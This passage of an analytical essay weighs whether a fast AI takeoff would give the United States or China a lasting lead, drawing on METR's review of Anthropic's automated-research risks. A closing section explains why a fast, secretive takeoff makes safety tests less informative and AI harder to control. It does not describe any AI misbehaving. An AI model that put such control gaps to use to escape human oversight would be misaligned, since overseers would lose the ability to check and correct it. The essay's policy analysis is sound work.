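Spillover has helped China stay close so far, but it would probably shrink in a takeoff. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, keeping their discoveries to themselves and living on money from investors or governments. Anthropic's redactions and unreleased models are small steps in that direction. Pachocki did the opposite when he published OpenAI's loss figures, though he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer idea of where the company stands.

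Complete secrecy would be hard to keep, because a leader that sells access to its models still shows rivals what is possible and gives them answers to train their own models on. But copying takes time. If a follower needs three months to reproduce a method and the leader's models double in capability every month, those models will have doubled three times by the time the follower has the method.

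Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't check it. A year without a bottleneck also wouldn't settle whether there is a limit, since ten times the labor would look the same with or without one just ahead. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and AI may speed up such tasks in research much more than deciding which questions to study.

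Of the conditions for a permanent lead, blocking rivals is the one China is least likely to meet. The United States has restricted China's access to chips since 2022, yet Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier most of the time. China would find it harder to restrict American access, because American companies already own most of the world's AI chips and keep many of them in American data centers. China could hack those data centers, stop selling materials that American factories need, or threaten war. Each would be risky before China had a decisive advantage, and the United States could respond in kind.

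The four conditions therefore fit a lasting American lead better than a lasting Chinese one. That gives the United States a reason to be ahead when a takeoff begins, but a weaker reason to reject every delay before then. If it entered an accelerating takeoff with a five-month lead instead of seven, it would be six times as capable as China a month before the blow-up, instead of eight. The United States would have a stronger reason to reject a rule that put China ahead, but only a long slowdown, or a short one when the two countries were almost level, would do that.

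### Why the same conditions make AI harder to control

A safety test is less informative in a faster takeoff, because the company will be using more advanced models by the time the test ends. On the accelerating path, if a developer begins a thirty-day test two months before the blow-up, its newest models will be twice as capable by the end of the test. If the company also keeps its work secret, fewer outsiders can notice a mistake. And a government that believed it had only a few months to stop a rival would want its AI to act before anyone had finished checking it.

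Companies may also have trouble recognizing that a takeoff has begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Kaplan writes that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because alignment is still so uncertain.

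Someone who opposes safety rules on the grounds that a lost lead would be permanent has to assume a fast takeoff, little shared knowledge, and no early limit on AI progress. Developers would also have the most difficulty keeping control of their AI under those conditions.
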